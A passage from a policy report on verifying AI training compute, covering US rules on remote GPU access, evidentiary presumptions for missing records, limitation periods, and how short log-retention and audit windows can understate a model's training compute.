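WilmerHale reports that the requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including foreign data-centre operators that had no part in importing it. US companies' data centres abroad are not exempt. The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

The bureau treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer, even if the chips stay where they are. A Frankfurt data centre that lawfully bought its H100s in 2025 would therefore need a licence to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in 2027. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that the rule covers computing supplied to an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company or provides it with models.

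Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting capacity between linked data centres, because the rule counts sites together if physical or digital links let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If a restricted company uses 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, its total is 800, which is above the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find it unclear whether an operator must also add up the capacity used by separate restricted customers.

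Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must obtain a licence by the 90-day deadline of 17 February 2027 if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), those that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, although WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold.

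### How missing information becomes presumed knowledge

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. Jones Day notes that under the export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. Without a further provision, a supplier could protect itself by asking no questions.

Under the new rule, the supplier should find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, that is a "red flag", the export rules' term for a warning sign. A supplier that cannot resolve the red flag may cancel the sale or apply for a licence. If it ships the chips anyway, it is presumed to have known of the restricted use.

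The older guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations only warned exporters who ignored an unexplained red flag that they "run the risk of having had" knowledge. The new presumption makes it easier for the bureau to prove a violation, because a record of the unanswered question may be enough unless the supplier can show it resolved the problem.

The presumption also gives suppliers a commercial reason to demand information before a sale, when the data centre's operator still wants the chips and so has good reason to answer. But the presumption concerns who uses the chips, so it does not help an authority find out how many operations a customer performed.

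The rule's effect on record-keeping is similarly limited. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the bureau expects parties to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks. The monthly reports for the five countries with new licence requirements list the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The rule also amends part 762, but at least some of that amendment probably only removes the two abolished licence exceptions. A data centre could probably answer all of a supplier's questions about its customers without keeping any log of their computing.

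### The dispute over the bureau's authority

The bureau issued guidance in 2009 that the export rules did not cover computing capacity, and reaffirmed it in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says the new rule narrows this position considerably but does not entirely abandon it.

The bureau can argue that it regulates the chips and their end use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it power over transfers within a foreign country, and the bureau reads a change of use as such a transfer. Its critics can answer that renting out computing is a service and that the customer never receives a chip. They can also point out that Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the bureau supported to extend its powers.

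The bureau also claims that a 2023 rule already required a licence if a restricted company was the remote user of more than half of a data centre's computing. It says companies that broke this rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past data-centre projects contestable. A presumption of knowledge would be especially harsh on suppliers to those projects, because they may not have known that they needed to collect the information.

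Challenging the rule in court would be difficult. The 2018 Act exempts the bureau's export-control decisions from the usual statutory route for judicial review, so a company would probably have to argue that the bureau exceeded its powers, or raise the point in its defence if the bureau tried to penalise it. The bureau's position may be less settled than the rule suggests. The bureau said in a press release (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale see as a sign of disagreement within the government.

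### A presumption about the compute figure

German tax law shows how missing records could directly affect a declared number. If a company fails to produce the required documentation of its dealings with foreign affiliates, the law presumes that its taxable income was higher than it declared. If the tax office can only estimate the income within a range, it may use the end that is worse for the company. The company can rebut the presumption with better evidence.

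An AI law could treat compute the same way, though the AI Act contains no such presumption. If the developer in the opening case had not kept utilisation records that such a law required, the AI Office could assume 60 per cent, the top of the usual range. The 30-day reservation would then amount to 1.54 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would have to show that the true total was lower, using saved checkpoints or records showing that the chips were doing other work for part of the month.

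### A full duty to prove compliance

Some laws go further and make the company prove its compliance even when no records are missing. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they handle personal data lawfully. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, after hackers stole data from an organisation, the organisation had to prove that its security measures were appropriate. It could do this by documenting measures it had taken.

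A developer's claim that it did no other training is much harder to prove than to disprove. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), an Oxford-led study of agreements between states, lists an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the challenges of verification. In the opening case, the developer claimed that it had trained the model nowhere else. One genuine invoice and job log from an undisclosed provider could disprove this, but to prove it, the developer would have to account for every chip it could have used, at any provider and under any subsidiary's name.

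The argument for such a duty is that the developer knows where it trained, while the authority would have to search. This is a good reason to make the developer prove the details of a run it has declared, because an honest developer has the job logs or could have kept them. But it is a weaker reason to make the developer prove that there were no other runs, because an honest developer would have no records to show for them.

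Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules for computing in data centres today, but could after about five years of serious work. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. A regulator dealing with one cooperative company would have an easier task, but a duty to rule out every possible hidden run would still require more evidence than current systems can provide.

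Iraq shows what can go wrong when the declaring party bears the burden of proof. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and give them up. Iraq secretly destroyed many of them that year and kept incomplete records. In January 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, reported that an Iraqi air force document and Iraq's declaration differed by 6,500 chemical bombs. He said inspectors had to treat the roughly 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent in those bombs as unaccounted for. After the US-led invasion, investigators found some old munitions but no stockpiles. Inspectors had good reason to be suspicious because Iraq had deceived them for years, but the missing records did not show that the weapons still existed.

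A law can make the duty easier to meet by specifying what counts as sufficient proof. It could require the developer to list all the chips it owns, produce an invoice for every payment to a compute provider that appears in its audited accounts, and have a senior manager sign a statement that the list is complete. This would probably reveal an ordinary second rental contract, but it might miss compute that an affiliate paid for or that an investor supplied in exchange for shares.

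### How much missing records reveal: an illustration

Whether missing records justify a presumption depends on how often honest firms lose them. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that 2 per cent of firms conceal training runs, and that records are missing for 80 per cent of these firms and 10 per cent of honest ones.

Among 10,000 firms, 200 would conceal runs, and 160 of those would have missing records. Of the 9,800 honest firms, 980 would have missing records too. The chance that a firm with missing records is concealing something is therefore:

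160 ÷ (160 + 980) ≈ 14%

A presumption of concealment would be wrong about six times out of seven. Now suppose that a legal retention duty reduces losses among honest firms to 1 per cent. Only 98 honest firms would have missing records:

160 ÷ (160 + 98) ≈ 62%

The concealing firms behave the same way in both calculations. Missing records become stronger evidence because honest firms now rarely lose theirs.

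The result also depends on how common concealment is. The table keeps the assumption that records are missing for 80 per cent of concealing firms.

| Share of firms that conceal runs | Chance of concealment if 10% of honest firms lose records | Chance of concealment if 1% of honest firms lose records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 29% |
| 2% | 14% | 62% |
| 10% | 47% | 90% |

Firms that conceal runs may also adapt. If a presumption led most of them to forge records instead of deleting them, so that only 20 per cent of them had missing records, the 62 per cent would fall to 29 per cent. An authority would then need the authenticity checks even more.

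There is no duty to retain compute totals, so the present situation is probably closer to the 14 per cent case than to the 62 per cent one. Even at 62 per cent, 98 of the 258 firms with missing records would be honest. Missing records could then justify asking a firm for an explanation, but a fine would need more evidence.

### Records deleted in good faith

Default settings can delete a record without anyone intending to hide it. Since 2015, a US federal judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic data were unfavourable to a party only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them. If the loss was careless, the judge may order only what is needed to repair the harm. This rule protects honest companies, but intent is hard to prove, so strictly requiring it would put much of the burden of proof back on the authority.

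A compromise would be to apply the presumption only to records the law required the company to keep at the time. The developer could rebut it with other evidence, such as the provider's allocation log. The presumption should not count against the developer if the provider lost records that only the provider had to keep. The US chip rule is stricter because it treats a data centre's inability to answer like a refusal, but the supplier can still avoid a violation by stopping the sale or obtaining a licence.

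### Self-incrimination

In the United States, a company generally cannot refuse to produce its logs on the ground that they would incriminate it, because the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination does not cover companies. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee cannot refuse to hand over a company's records even if doing so might incriminate him. An employee can still refuse to give testimony that could incriminate him.

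EU law gives companies somewhat more protection. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents from a company but may not force it to admit the infringement that the Commission has to prove. The same principle would probably apply to the AI Act, so the AI Office could ask for job logs and chip counts but could not make the developer say whether it deliberately under-declared. A presumption should therefore depend on missing records rather than on a refusal to admit wrongdoing.

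### Small firms

Keeping records costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. This is a minor problem for developers near the EU threshold, because renting the chips costs about $11 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, and storing invoices and job logs costs very little by comparison.

Companies far below the threshold need not keep as many records. Performing 10^25 operations on H100s takes at least 1.4 million chip-hours, so a law could accept invoices for fewer chip-hours as sufficient proof that a company is below the threshold, unless the authority had evidence of other computing.

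The US rule may be harder on small data centres, because even one with no restricted customers has to check who owns its customers before it can satisfy a supplier. It must do this without a precise definition of "sufficient" information. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026, Center for Strategic and International Studies) describes the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. Small companies without specialist lawyers would probably find this most difficult. A standard questionnaire, which the bureau would accept if the answers were complete and plausible, would reduce compliance costs.

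### Penalties

An authority should rely less on a presumption when the consequences are more serious. Civil penalties for US export violations can reach twice the value of the transaction. If a supplier shipped 800 H100s at an assumed price of $30,000 each without a required licence, the maximum penalty would be $48 million. The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knew, so the presumption could determine whether it owed anything.

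To convict a supplier of a crime, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it acted wilfully. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court barred presumptions that shift the burden of proof about intent to the defendant. An unanswered questionnaire could be evidence, but it probably could not replace proof of the supplier's intent.

The size of a fine also affects whether companies keep their records. If the fine for missing records were much lower than the fine for a false declaration, a developer that had concealed a run would still gain by deleting its logs. But if the two fines were equal, an honest developer that lost its logs could pay as much as a dishonest one.

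If a declaration is disputed, the AI Office could instead treat the model as above the threshold without fining the developer. A developer that had deleted its logs to avoid the systemic-risk duties would then have to meet them anyway. An honest developer would bear the cost of those duties until it found other evidence of its compute or convinced the Commission that its model posed no systemic risk.

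## Look-back periods and what short audit windows miss

An authority entitled to demand a usage log may still receive only part of it, because providers usually delete such logs on a rolling basis. Records from the start of a training run are deleted first, so the remaining records can look like those of a smaller run.

### How much of a run the records still show

Suppose a run lasted D days and ended L days before the authority demanded the records, and the provider deletes each record R days after making it. The run began D + L days before the demand, but the oldest surviving record is only R days old. The records therefore cover the last R − L days of the run:

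Surviving share = (R − L) ÷ D

A result below 0 means that nothing survives, and a result above 1 means that everything does. The formula treats the share of days as the share of compute, which assumes that the chips worked at a steady pace.

For example, a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days. The authority asks for the logs 200 days after the run ended, and the provider keeps them for 230 days. The remaining logs cover only the last 30 days of the run, so they show 30 per cent of the compute, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although the run used twice that amount. The provider would have to keep logs for 250 days for them to show 10^25 FLOP, and for 300 days for them to show the whole run.

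An investigator who knows that the logs are incomplete can extrapolate from them. The surviving 30 days show a rate of 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so if the invoice covers 100 days, the whole run would total 2 × 10^25 FLOP at that rate. This is only an estimate, because the developer may have used fewer chips in the first 70 days, but it would justify further questions. The logs are most misleading when nobody knows when the run began.

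Records of short runs disappear faster. If the provider keeps records for 400 days, the log of the 21-day run in the opening case would be complete until 379 days after the run ended and empty from day 400.

### How long runs last and how long models wait for release

An authority can see a whole run only if providers keep their records for at least D + L days. L includes the delay before the model's release and the time the authority takes to become suspicious.

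Epoch AI analysed 38 leading language models and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. It estimates that leading developers will reach this limit in 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, using about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. If OpenAI used compute at a steady rate, any 40-day audit window would have shown less than 10^25 FLOP.

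The wait before release varies more. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and other improvements before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes.

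For other models, the training cutoff, meaning the date of the newest training data, gives a rough upper limit on the time between the end of training and release. Jozefiak's *How Stale Is Your AI?* lists a cutoff of 16 February 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a release date of 9 July. Training cannot have ended before the newest data existed, so the gap was at most 143 days. It was probably shorter, because developers refine a model after its main training run. Developers have published cutoffs for only half of the 20 models on the list.

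The table combines these figures with assumed delays between a model's release and the authority's demand.

| Length of run | From end of training to release | From release to demand | Retention period needed to see the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 weeks | 6 months | About 280 days |
| 4 months | 5 months | 1 year | About 635 days |
| 9 months | 6 months | 2 years | About 1,180 days |

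Google Cloud keeps its administrative log for 400 days, which would cover the first case, and its ten-minute metrics for 24 months, which would cover the first two. In the third case, little would remain by default except cost data and any scheduler records the developer had kept.

### Runs that cross a reporting date

An audit window can hide part of a run even if every record survives. Under the compute provisioning audit that Avellar and Grunewald propose, cloud companies would report each customer's compute twice a year. Suppose a developer starts a 140-day run on 22 April and uses 10^23 FLOP a day. It uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP by 30 June and another 7 × 10^24 by the time the run ends in September. The total of 1.4 × 10^25 is well above the EU threshold, but neither half-yearly report would show a total above it. This could happen by accident to any run that starts in late April.

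One answer is to lower the compute threshold at which an auditor asks questions. A run of up to six months spans at most two half-yearly periods, so at least half of its compute must fall in one of them. A threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP per period would therefore flag every such run that reached 10^25 FLOP.

It would also produce many false alarms, because a customer's total includes experiments, synthetic data and models that the developer never releases, as Denain and Wu point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). If the final run is less than half of the total, a developer could set off the alarm with a model trained on 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU threshold. The alarm helps an auditor choose whom to question, but the auditor still needs to know how much compute went into each model.

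### Slow runs on small clusters

A developer can also stay below the level in each period by training slowly. The US limit on remote access by restricted companies, 12 million TPP, equals about 758 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day and take about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. A 180-day audit window would cover at most 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 47 per cent of the run. Three consecutive windows starting on the first day of training would cover 4.7 × 10^24, 4.7 × 10^24 and 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

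Such a run would be unusually long. A simple formula reproduces Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months for the longest worthwhile run, using its figures for yearly progress in algorithms (threefold) and in computing per dollar (1.35-fold):

Longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years

For a customer at the US limit, newer chips would not help much, because the limit applies to computing power, not the number of chips. Without the second term, the result rises to 0.91 years, or about 11 months. In that time the 758 chips would perform about 8.6 × 10^24 operations at 40 per cent utilisation, just short of the threshold. At 50 per cent, they would pass it after about 309 days. Economic reasons therefore make this blind spot less likely to matter but do not rule it out.

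### Training that continues after release

An audit window that covers the original training run can miss compute the developer adds later. Erben and colleagues expect some developers to update their models continuously, so that compute accumulates without a clear start or end. A developer that released a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and added 2 × 10^23 every month would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 after five months. An audit that covered only six months of these updates would show 1.2 × 10^24.

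Post-training, the refinement that follows the main run, used to take too little compute to matter much, but that has begun to change. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. At that share, a model whose main run took 9 × 10^24 FLOP would take 1.125 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggest that the United States ignore fine-tuning that uses up to 15 per cent of the original training compute and count it if it exceeds that share, whether the developer adds it at once or in stages. Using published data on how models improve with compute, they calculate that 14.4 per cent more training compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2 per cent, the smallest change they consider statistically detectable. They wrote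 the proposal for Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked.

The 15 per cent rule would spare regulators from tracking tens of thousands of slightly modified models. But it would not suit the EU's cumulative threshold, because in the opening case another 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, only 12 per cent of the original compute, would take the model over 10^25. The rule would also need a long look-back period, because six rounds of 3 per cent each would together exceed the limit, and a short window might cover only two of them.

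### Compute inherited from earlier models

The largest omissions can come from models a developer trained years earlier. Pistillo and Villalobos describe model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parts to an existing model and continues training. In the experiments they cite, this saved 20 to 76 per cent of the compute needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP in early 2024, then expanded it and trained the expanded model with another 7 × 10^24 FLOP in July 2026. Under the Commission's rules, the total includes the earlier compute and comes to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but an audit of the second half of 2026 would find only 7 × 10^24.

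Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower threshold for expanded models, for example 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU. The authority could then classify the model in this example from recent records alone. However, the amount of compute that expanded models inherit varies widely. In one experiment they cite, training the small starting model took only 1 per cent of the total compute. A lower threshold would treat a model with that history as if it had inherited a great deal.

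Distillation raises a different problem because the compute used to train the older "teacher" model does not count towards the "student" that learns from it. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to produce a student below the threshold. If the teacher took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the student 3 × 10^24, the developer could truthfully declare 3 × 10^24 under the Commission's rules, as long as that figure included any compute used to generate private training data.

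They propose that a regulator either cover every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold or divide the threshold by ten for reused models, which would make it 10^24 FLOP in the EU. The factor of ten is at the high end of mixed results. It rests partly on students about a tenth of their teacher's size, but a smaller size does not show that a student reached equal ability with a tenth of the compute. In another comparison they show, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a factor of 2.5. A rule based on the teacher avoids this uncertainty, but the authority would need the teacher's compute records, which are older than the student's and may concern a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

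Leading developers appear to reuse older models often. *A week of new models*, an industry newsletter from April 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model since GPT-4.5 with a newly trained base, and that the GPT-5 versions in between added post-training to an existing base. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026. If the newsletter is right, logs kept for one year would have had no record of the run that made up most of GPT-5.4's training, even on the day GPT-5.4 came out.

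*Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, an August 2026 blog post, tested models on dated news events and inferred that all of Anthropic's Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards share one main training run that ended around December 2025. The post describes its conclusions as speculation. To confirm them, an authority would need the developer's own record of which model came from which.

### Models trained before the duty began

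A retention period doesn't help if nobody had to keep the records at the time. EU developers have until August 2027 to document models that were already on the market in August 2025. If one of them trained a model from January to April 2024, the run will have ended about 1,190 days before that deadline. Of the default cloud retention periods listed earlier in this report, only the one for exported cost data could still cover the run.

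The developer can still count the model's parameters, and it may have kept its training log. Without the log, it may only be able to give a range for the number of tokens, and therefore for the compute. A new retention law cannot restore the missing files, but an authority can ask developers now to list the models they expect to document and to stop deleting what they still have. A range is enough for a model far above or below the threshold. For a model close to it, such as one declared at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the authority may have to accept that it cannot check the figure.

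### Fixed and variable look-back periods

Lawmakers can set one look-back period for everybody, as US export law does, or lengthen it for serious cases, as US tax law does.

| Area of law | Ordinary period | Longer periods | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, civil penalties | 5 years | None | The violation |
| US sanctions under the main emergency-powers statute | 10 years | None | The violation |
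| US federal income tax | 3 years | 6 years for large omissions, no limit for fraud | Normally the filing of the return |
| German income tax | 4 years | 5 years for reckless under-reporting, 10 for evasion | Normally the end of the calendar year in which the taxpayer filed |
| EU Digital Services Act, fines by the Commission | 5 years | None | The infringement, or the end of a continuing one |

The five-year limit for export violations comes from a general federal statute on civil penalties, and prosecutors normally have five years as well. If a supplier shipped chips without a required licence in January 2027, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to begin proceedings by January 2032, even if it first heard of the shipment in December 2031. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that this period starts when a fraud occurs, not when the government discovers it. The Court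 reasoned that defendants need to know when their liability ends, and that courts would struggle to establish when a large agency first knew of the fraud.

In 2024 Congress extended the look-back period for sanctions violations from five years to ten but left the one for export controls unchanged. The Treasury office that enforces sanctions then raised its record-keeping requirement to ten years too. Otherwise, companies would have been free to destroy the evidence halfway through the new period.

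The AI Act's article on fines for developers of general-purpose models, as adopted in 2024, sets no limitation period and leaves procedural details to further rules. Without a fixed period, the EU courts would still expect the Commission to act within a reasonable time. A fixed period like the Digital Services Act's would be easier for both sides to apply. A false statement that a developer never corrected might count as a continuing infringement, but that is uncertain.

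The US tax authority normally has three years to assess more tax, or six if the taxpayer left out income worth more than 25 per cent of the gross income stated in the return. There is no time limit if the taxpayer filed a fraudulent return or none at all, but the authority has to prove the fraud.

These periods would need adjusting for compute. Suppose the true total in the opening case was 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The omission would be 22 per cent of the declared 9 × 10^24, so the ordinary three-year period would apply. A 25 per cent rule would apply the six-year period from 1.125 × 10^25, but the Commission's margin for honest estimates extends to 1.17 × 10^25, which is 30 per cent above the declared figure. The threshold for a large omission should be above 30 per cent, because a developer could otherwise face six years of uncertainty over an estimate the guidelines allow.

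Tax law also rewards openness in a way that would suit compute declarations. Income does not count as omitted if the return disclosed it clearly enough for the tax authority to understand the issue. Likewise, a developer that disclosed which synthetic data or earlier models it had left out of its compute total could keep the shorter look-back period, even if the Commission later disagreed with its method.

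A look-back period that is longer for serious cases has a weakness, because nobody knows in advance which cases will turn out to be serious. Germany gives its tax offices ten years in cases of evasion, but businesses may discard invoices after eight, and the longer period for evasion doesn't extend the duty to keep them. If an authority could look back six years for large omissions but companies could delete their records after three, the records needed to prove the size of an omission might be gone. The retention period has to match the longest look-back period in which the records will be needed.

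### Remedies for short windows

Lawmakers can keep more information, stop its deletion once a question arises, or change when the periods start. The table compares the main options.

| Remedy | Storage cost | Privacy | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A running total for each model | Negligible | No personal data, but the totals reveal business plans | High, if the law defines which earlier models count |
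| Summaries for ten years, raw logs for three | Low, unless the developer must also keep checkpoints | Names can go after three years | High, because the dates are fixed |
| Orders to preserve records | Limited to the files in question | May freeze staff data for months | Depends on clear conditions and an end date |
| Retention until some years after release | Hard to predict | User-level logs may last much longer | Low for cloud companies that do not know the release date |
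| A limitation period that starts at discovery | None directly | Companies may keep more data to defend themselves | Low without a final deadline |

**Running totals.** A running total follows the model instead of the calendar. Suppose the developer in the opening case updated its model three times after release:

| Date | Compute added (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, main run | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
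| December 2025, update | 4 × 10^23 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| April 2026, update | 4 × 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| August 2026, update | 3 × 10^23 | 1.01 × 10^25 |

An audit covering March to August 2026 would show additions of 7 × 10^23, but the running total shows that the last update took the model over the threshold. A developer building on an older model would carry that model's total forward. If the developer later merged two versions with a common ancestor, it should count the shared compute once, as Erben and colleagues recommend.

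Cloud companies can't keep this total alone, because they track compute by customer, not by model. The developer would have to divide its compute between models, and the cloud company could confirm only that the sum did not exceed what the developer had used. A false early entry would also make every later total wrong. The authority therefore has to check the largest entries while detailed records still exist.

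Erben and colleagues say that, for verification, developers should keep records of the chips allocated to each training phase, measured utilisation, the estimation method and its assumptions, the duration, and the model's architecture. If cloud companies also kept daily totals of each customer's chip-hours, the share of chip-hours still on record would stay at 100 per cent for as long as they kept those totals.

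Storage cost is a weak argument for deleting chip readings quickly. If each of 10,000 chips sends 20 readings a second and each reading takes 8 bytes, a 21-day run produces about 2.9 terabytes. At the $20 per terabyte per month assumed earlier, three years of storage would cost about $2,100, compared with roughly $10 million for renting the chips. Hourly averages would take less than a gigabyte. Checkpoints are far larger, so a duty to keep them would need a separate justification.

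An authority cannot detect training jobs labelled as evaluations from summaries alone, so it would still need the raw logs for a time. Keeping them for three years would preserve the whole run in the first two cases of the earlier table, but only about the last two-thirds of the nine-month run. After three years, the developer could keep fingerprints of the deleted logs and a random sample of the original logs with staff names removed.

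An order to preserve records stops further deletion but cannot recover records already deleted. In the example of the 100-day run with 230-day retention, an order issued 130 days after training ended would save the whole log. An order on day 200 would save 30 per cent, and one on day 230 would save nothing. Between day 130 and day 230, each day of delay loses evidence of another 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

An authority should be able to order a provider to preserve records on modest suspicion and seek access to them later. US law separates these steps for criminal and other official investigations. Under the Stored Communications Act, a government body can ask a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while it seeks a court order or other legal process to obtain them. The EU has had preservation orders for electronic evidence since August 2026, but only for criminal proceedings,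 so the AI Office could not use them for an administrative check.

Information from outside the records may give a regulator an early reason to issue a preservation order. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a misconfigured website exposed draft announcements in which Anthropic said it had finished training Claude Mythos, a model it had not yet announced. A regulator with the necessary powers could have asked for the training logs to be preserved at that point, without accusing anyone of a false declaration.

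A retention period that starts at release solves the problem of models released months after training, but the cloud company would have to learn when its customer released the model. The period would also never start for some models, since *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a developer may use a model internally for its whole lifetime. The law could instead require cloud companies to keep records until five years after training or three years after release, whichever is later. They would then keep records for five years after training if the model was released six months after training, and for seven years if it was released four years after training.

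For reused models, the period could restart with each new release, which would preserve a base model's records for as long as developers built on it. Without a cap, the cloud company might have to keep those records indefinitely. It would be simpler to let the company delete its logs on a fixed date and require the developer to carry the verified total forward.

Starting the limitation period at discovery would help most against deliberate concealment, since a developer could not escape enforcement by staying silent for five years. It would not preserve evidence, because a company cannot know in advance when an authority will discover something, and so how long to keep its records. It also invites disputes about when the authority knew enough. A law could allow cases within three years of discovery, but no later than ten years after the model's release. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice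 have promised to keep their documentation for the same ten years.
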